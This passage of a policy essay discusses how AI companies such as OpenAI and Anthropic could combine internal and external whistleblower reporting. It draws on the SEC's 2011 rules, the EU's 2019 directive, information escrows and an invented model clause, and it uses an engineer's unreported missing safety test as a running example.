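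An employee's information could also reach OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee through Transluce, if Transluce verified it and included it in its findings. Under its agreement, Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. OpenAI's reporting policy doesn't give staff such a direct route. But Transluce is not an independent reporting channel, because OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides on any request for more access.

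None of these terms protects an employee the way a whistleblower law does. If OpenAI or Anthropic wants staff to tell evaluators about problems, it should promise in writing not to punish them for it and not to try to find out who spoke. After the dismissals, Wang wrote that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell the auditors what was really going on.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

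OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over alleged leaks before. It fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, but it was unclear what information they had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner was on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal.

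Aschenbrenner also says that an internal report contributed to his dismissal. After a major security incident, he gave the board a memo warning that foreign spies could steal the company's models and research. According to his account, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department then gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned. Mowshowitz wrote at the time that he had seen no denial of these claims, but they are still only Aschenbrenner's account of private conversations.

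In both cases, OpenAI accused safety researchers of mishandling information they had shared with outside experts, and the researchers said they had shared nothing sensitive. But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI explicitly cited his warning to the board. None of the three researchers dismissed in 2026 has said that OpenAI gave a safety concern as the reason, although Korbak believes that was the real reason.

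Aschenbrenner's account is therefore more directly relevant to internal-first rules. If it is accurate, OpenAI might only have warned him for sending a document to outsiders, and it fired him because he had also taken a concern to its board.

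## How can a policy combine internal and external reporting?

The SEC in 2011 and the EU in 2019 considered requiring staff to report internally first but decided against it. They still wanted companies to hear about problems early, so they looked for other ways to encourage internal reports. An AI company can use some of their methods in its policy. It can also set stricter rules for reports to recipients such as journalists, where the law leaves it more freedom.

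### The SEC's rules of 2011

The Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to pay people whose information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. In November 2010, the agency proposed rules and asked whether staff should have to report internally first to qualify for an award. More than two dozen large companies, including Google and General Electric, wanted that condition, according to *Corporate America Weighs In On SEC Whistleblower Rules*.

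The SEC (2011) set out the arguments on both sides when it published the final rules. Supporters of the condition said it would let companies correct misconduct early, report themselves to the agency, and clear up misunderstandings before officials spent time on them. A group that included the US Chamber of Commerce predicted that staff would face "an irresistible temptation" to go to the SEC unless the agency gave them a strong reason to use internal channels.

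Opponents answered that many people would keep quiet rather than risk retaliation, and that companies would have less reason to improve their internal systems. Senator Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote that the condition would be "at odds with the law Congress wrote". One whistleblower group submitted a study of people who had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government and keep a share of the money. About 90% of them had also reported internally, without any incentive. The SEC doubted that this would hold for its own programme, because filing such a lawsuit is much harder than sending a tip.

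The SEC commissioners voted 3–2 on 25 May 2011 to adopt the rules without requiring internal reporting first, according to McDermott's *SEC Whistleblower Rules Encourage but Do Not Require Internal Reporting* (2011). They expected that some people would report nothing if they had to report internally first. They also wanted to be able to investigate before a company could destroy documents or tamper with witnesses. They pointed out that even a good anonymous hotline can't protect someone's identity if only a few people have access to the information, as is the case for the engineer.

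Several commenters wanted to go beyond a condition on awards and let companies discipline staff who broke an internal reporting rule. POGO's *Groups Oppose Industry Proposals to Gut the SEC and CFTC Whistleblower Programs* describes a draft bill in Congress that would have legalised retaliation whenever a company's policies barred staff from contacting the government. Neither proposal became law.

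#### How the 120 days work

Someone who reports internally first could lose an award to a colleague who goes straight to the SEC, because information that arrives after an investigation has begun must meet a higher standard. To prevent this, the SEC treats a report it receives within 120 days of an internal report as if it had arrived on the date of the internal one.

Suppose an accountant reports a fraud to her company's compliance team on 1 March. On 1 May, a colleague tells the SEC about the same fraud, and the SEC opens an investigation.

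- If the accountant writes to the SEC by 29 June, the agency treats her report as if it had arrived on 1 March. She counts as the first to report, provided her information was specific and credible enough to start an investigation.
- If she writes on 5 July, her report has the July date. She then has to show that it significantly contributed to a case the SEC was already working on.

In the first case, the colleague can still earn an award if his information significantly contributed. The SEC originally proposed 90 days, which would have ended on 30 May. Some commenters wanted 180 days or more, but the agency limited the period to 120 because it wanted to receive information quickly.

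The accountant could write to the SEC on 2 March, or on the same day as her internal report. She can wait up to 120 days and still have the SEC treat her report as made on the date she reported internally. An exhaustion requirement would instead set a minimum wait before she could go to the SEC.

The SEC added a second incentive. If the company investigates an internal report and passes the results to the agency, the person who made the report gets credit for everything the company found. A vague suspicion could therefore earn an award if the company's investigators turned it into a strong case. People qualify if they report internally before they go to the SEC or at the same time. The whistleblower lawyer Kohn (2011), in *The SEC's Final Whistleblower Rules*, concluded that the agency had combined ideas from companies and public interest advocates.

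#### A stricter rule for officers and compliance staff

The SEC was stricter with officers, directors, auditors and compliance staff who learn of misconduct through their work. They usually can't earn an award until 120 days after they tell a supervisor or a senior body such as the audit committee. If the supervisor or senior body already knew, the 120 days start when the whistleblower received the information. The wait affects only the award, so a compliance officer can still report to the SEC on the first day.

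The SEC first proposed a "reasonable time" instead of a number of days, but commenters found this too vague. The 120-day wait doesn't apply if the person reasonably believes that a report is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury, or that the company is obstructing an investigation. The SEC warned companies not to treat the 120 days as a "grace period" for deciding what to do.

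### How the EU dropped its internal-first condition

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) put internal reporting first, with exceptions. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission*, a summary of the proposal, lists several grounds for skipping a channel, including an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, a risk of irreversible damage, and the "particular circumstances of the case".

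Parliament and the national governments then negotiated the text. By the end of 2018, a large majority of governments could support almost all of the working draft, except for its legal basis and the areas of law it covered, according to the Council of the EU (2019). A table that negotiators used in February and March 2019, also called *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), lists conditions for protecting external reports with the note "Not maintained".

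Without an internal-first condition, authorities might receive many weak reports that employers could have dealt with. The compromise text in the same table addresses this by letting national authorities close clearly minor cases, set aside repeated reports that add nothing new, and deal with serious breaches first when many reports arrive. In effect, the negotiators made authorities responsible for filtering reports, a job the 2018 proposal had largely given to employers.

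Parliament also proposed that authorities give feedback within two months, or four in justified cases, but the negotiators kept the Commission's limits of three and six months. Even two months would have been too slow for someone worried about a release ten days away.

The European Parliament approved the directive on 16 April 2019, in a resolution titled *Protection of persons reporting on breaches of Union law* (2019). Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, records 591 votes in favour, 29 against and 33 abstentions. Member states had until 17 December 2021 to put the directive into national law.

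Neither decision allows a clean comparison of the two rules, because the EU's internal-first version never came into force and the SEC introduced free choice and its awards at the same time.

### Designs an AI company could adopt

Suppose the engineer discovers on 4 March that nobody ran the required test, and the release is planned for 14 March. The table uses invented deadlines to show when her concern could first reach an authority under different policy designs.

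| Design | First day an authority could hear | Time from release |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement with free choice | 4 March | 10 days before |
| Two-day internal deadline | 6 March | 8 days before |
| Internal-first with exceptions, 30-day process | 4 March if an exception applies, otherwise 3 April | 10 days before, or 20 days after |
| Copy to an authority | 4 March | 10 days before |
| Independent holder with a cut-off date | 11 March at the latest | 3 days before |
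| Different rules for different recipients | 4 March if authorities are always open | 10 days before |

Where the law protects direct reports to authorities, a company can't apply the two-day deadline or the internal-first rule to those reports. It could still apply either one to reports made to evaluators or journalists.

#### Encouragement with free choice

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask staff to raise concerns internally first. A company could make that request more persuasive by offering something in return, such as an answer before the release, a reviewer who had no part in the decision, and a dated receipt for the concern.

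Like the SEC's 120-day period, the receipt would make sure the engineer doesn't lose out by reporting internally first. The SEC advises internal reporters to keep written records of what they reported, how, to whom and when. If the company gave the engineer a signed copy of her report on 4 March, she could later prove what the company knew and when.

AIWI takes no position on the order of reporting, but it asks companies to publish their timetables for investigations and feedback, their appeal process and the external options open to staff. These details would help the engineer judge whether an internal report could produce an answer before 14 March.

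Letting staff choose where to report also gives the company a reason to run a good internal channel, because staff who distrust it can go elsewhere. This freedom helps people less if they are afraid to use it. AIWI reports that, according to at least one former insider, managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. A company that wants staff to choose freely should not record who reads the policy or looks up the authorities' contact details.

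#### A short internal deadline

Under this design, the engineer reports internally and may go outside the company after two days. The two days give the head of testing enough time to find out whether another team ran a substitute test, which prevents most false alarms. The time limit also stops the company from keeping a case open indefinitely.

Staff must be free to report externally once the deadline passes, whatever the company has replied. Otherwise, the company could extend the wait just by saying it is still looking into the concern. A set number of days also works better than "a reasonable time", for the reason the SEC's commenters gave.

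A company could copy the SEC's rule that the waiting period before outside reporting starts immediately if the people in charge already know about the problem. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal by 12 August 2026. If OpenAI had used this rule with a two-day waiting period, an employee who learned on 12 August that the team knew could have written to the Australian government on 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI did.

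Two days is too short to settle whether a test was hard enough, so in that kind of dispute the deadline would delay the outside report without resolving much. A short deadline also doesn't protect the evidence or the engineer's identity, because two days is enough time to write a memo or work out which of seven people wrote a report.

#### Internal-first with exceptions

The Commission's 2018 proposal and New York's whistleblower law both follow this pattern. A company's version might let staff skip internal reporting if they expect retaliation or the loss of evidence, if there is an imminent danger, or if the leadership is involved. An internal-first rule does the most harm in these situations, so the exceptions seem to solve the problem completely.

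The engineer would have trouble using any of them.

- **Imminent danger.** The release is ten days away, but she can't show that the model is dangerous, because nobody ran the test that might have revealed it.
- **Conflicted leadership.** She doesn't know whether a senior manager approved the omission.
- **Retaliation.** Nobody has threatened her, and the risk depends partly on who approved the omission.
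- **Loss of evidence.** Nobody seems to be altering the log, and they may have no reason to until she asks about it.

She could learn more by asking the head of testing, but that would mean reporting internally first. If she skips the internal step and her employer later decides that no exception applied, she could lose her job. The exceptions therefore work best for people who already have strong evidence of bad faith, and cautious people with incomplete evidence would probably wait.

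To rely on an imminent violation under the SEC's exception, officers and compliance staff have to show that responsible managers knew about it and were not taking steps to prevent it. A company could be more generous and waive the internal step whenever a senior person might have approved the conduct. But that waiver would cover most serious concerns, so the internal-first rule would apply mainly to minor ones.

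#### A copy to an authority

A company could add an option to its reporting form that sends the same report to an authority. The company would learn of the concern on the first day, but it could not delay the report or keep it from the authority.

An external report can still leave the company a chance to fix the problem itself. The SEC often contacts a company after receiving a complaint, describes the allegations and lets the company investigate and report back. It may first consider what the alleged conduct was, how senior the people involved were and what it knows about the company's culture. The authority can therefore give an honest company time to respond, but investigate quietly if it suspects that managers are involved. An internal-first rule gives the company that time even if its managers are involved.

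On 4 March, the engineer would send the short version of her report, which contains no dangerous detail, to both recipients. If another team had run a substitute test, the company could tell the official within a day or two, and the report would have taken only a little of the official's time. If the head of testing wrote a memo on 5 March to justify an exception, it would come too late to mislead the official.

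If staff can choose to send a report outside the company as well, the company must not be able to see who did so, and an outside supplier should therefore run the form. Sending every report outside automatically would avoid that problem, because nobody would have to choose. But it could discourage people who only want to ask whether something is wrong, so the company would need a separate, informal way to ask questions.

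A simultaneous copy doesn't hide the engineer from her employer, but an authority has her account on record before anyone can dismiss her.

#### An independent holder

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to help people who are afraid to be the first to speak. A person deposits an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if conditions set in advance are met. In the paper's main example, sexual harassment, a victim might tell the intermediary to forward her complaint once two more people have accused the same man.

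Each person takes a smaller risk, because she knows she won't be the only accuser. The allegations can also corroborate each other better than public ones, because the depositors can't have copied accounts they haven't seen. If several of them describe the same behaviour and haven't colluded, each account becomes more credible.

A case from aviation shows why it could matter whether employees know about each other's safety concerns. After the death of Joshua Dean, who had raised concerns about Boeing, ten more employees went public with theirs. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, argue that each of the Boeing whistleblowers had seen hazards but didn't know about the others, so none of them could show how widespread the problem was. They would have been harder to dismiss as a group.

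The drawback is that some reports are never released. Suppose the engineer tells the holder to release her report only if one of the six colleagues who can read the logs makes a matching report. If each has an independent 10% chance of doing so before the company releases the model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. In the other 53% of cases, the holder would still be withholding her report when the company released the model.

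She could avoid this by setting a release date. The holder would send her report to an authority as soon as a matching one arrived, or on 11 March if none did, unless she cancelled it because somebody had shown her the test results. This would also give the company a week to resolve the matter without knowing that a report is waiting. Ayres and Unkovic want depositors to keep the right to go ahead alone at any time, so she could also release it earlier.

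The holder should be someone outside the company, probably a lawyer, because US trade-secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to lawyers about suspected violations of law. A deposit with anyone else might count as a leak unless the company had agreed to the arrangement.

Ayres and Unkovic suggest that an intermediary could also release allegations to a newspaper, though they note that this might expose the intermediary to defamation claims. This works poorly for dangerous technical information, because a second report makes the allegation more believable without making the details safer to publish.

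#### Different rules for different recipients

All these designs are easier to use if a company varies them according to who receives the report. Wilson and colleagues, writing for four nonprofit groups, distinguish reports to the employer, to government and to the public. Under the law they propose, staff could tell the government about significant risks to public welfare, illegal acts and breaches of a company's public commitments without first reporting internally. Staff could share trade secrets with oversight bodies but not with the public.

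This gives staff more freedom to report where a leak could do less damage. The engineer could write to an authority on 4 March, while a journalist would have to wait or do without the logs. But the three categories leave out evaluators, so a private organisation such as METR would count as part of the public, even if the company had already given it access to similar material.

Staff also need to know which category a recipient belongs to. A good channel for reporting to government could reduce leaks to the press if staff knew about it. Wilson and colleagues quote one AI employee who thought anonymous disclosure to journalists might work best for urgent concerns but would have preferred a more structured channel. Another employee knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement.

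### A model clause

The following clause combines several of these designs. It is an invented example, and a company would need to adapt it to local law.

> 1. We would like to hear your concern, and if it affects a planned release we will answer within 48 hours. But you may report any concern about safety, the law or a company commitment to a competent authority at any time, without reporting it internally first, telling us or asking permission. The attached list gives authorities and their secure contact details.
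> 2. You may report to the safety institutes on the list in the same way, whether or not they can enforce the law.
> 3. You may raise a concern with an evaluator on the list at any time, and share any material that our agreement with it covers. To share other confidential material, you must first ask the board's safety committee. If the committee does not refuse in writing within 48 hours, you may share the material. If it refuses, you may tell the evaluator that it did.
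> 4. You may criticise us in public if you do not reveal confidential information. You may give the press confidential information about a serious danger if you have told an authority and it has not said within 30 days that it is looking into the matter, or if serious harm is likely before an authority can act. You may reveal only what people need to understand the danger.
> 5. You may send weapon-making instructions and details of unfixed security flaws only through the secure routes on the list, and never to the press.
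> 6. We will not punish you for a report that you make reasonably and in line with this clause, even if you are mistaken. We will not try to find out whether you made one. These promises also protect contractors and former staff, and you can enforce them as part of your contract.

**Authorities.** The clause covers "any concern", so staff don't have to decide whether a broken promise also breaks the law. An Anthropic employee could report a missed briefing to the Long-Term Benefit Trust even if no statute required the briefing. Some authorities will have no power over such a matter, but they can tell her so, and she won't have risked her job by asking. The company's promise to answer within 48 hours gives staff a reason to report internally, but they aren't penalized if they don't.

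Naming AI safety institutes in the policy's list of outside contacts removes doubt about whether they count as authorities. It should also reduce the legal risk of writing to a foreign institute. A company can authorise people to share its own trade secrets, so an engineer in San Francisco who wrote to the UK AI Security Institute would have her employer's permission. But the company can't waive export controls or other national security laws, and the list should show where those apply.

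An employee can describe her concern to an evaluator at once. The 48-hour deadline applies only to confidential material that the evaluator's agreement doesn't cover. If the committee doesn't reply in that time, she may share the material, so the company can't block her by failing to respond. The company can still withhold details such as a model's architecture, but it has to refuse in writing, and the evaluator will know that it refused.

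Asking the committee for permission would identify the engineer, so they might prefer to tell the evaluator only that a required test seems to be missing.

Allowing staff to go to the press is the most difficult choice, and the one American companies would be most likely to resist, since US law usually lets them ban such disclosures altogether. The clause makes staff go to an authority before the press, because publication is irreversible and an official can give a second opinion. They don't have to go to the company first, because a manager with a stake in the release could then delay the warning.

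The 30 days are a compromise. They are much shorter than the three months EU law usually gives an authority, but much longer than the engineer has. If the authority did not respond, she could not show a reporter the records before 14 March unless serious harm was likely before the authority could act. She might be unable to prove that for the same reason she can't prove an imminent danger.

Silence from an authority is also hard to interpret. The SEC, for example, doesn't usually confirm that it is investigating, so a staff member could go to the press after 30 days and disrupt an investigation she didn't know about. If the clause required proof that the authority had done nothing, hardly anyone could use it. A company could reduce the problem by listing authorities that promise to reply, such as the European AI Office. In the EU and the UK, staff would keep any wider right to go public that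 the law gives them.

The clause on dangerous details restricts only two narrow kinds of information, and it works only if the company sets up the secure routes before anyone needs them.

The promise not to look for people who report concerns also has to bind leak investigators. An investigator who came across an employee's letter to an authority would have to stop reading it and keep it from the employee's managers. AIWI asks companies to state clearly that their policies create rights that individuals can enforce. Even then, a company might rewrite the clause after receiving an unwelcome report, so it should promise that later changes won't apply to concerns already raised.
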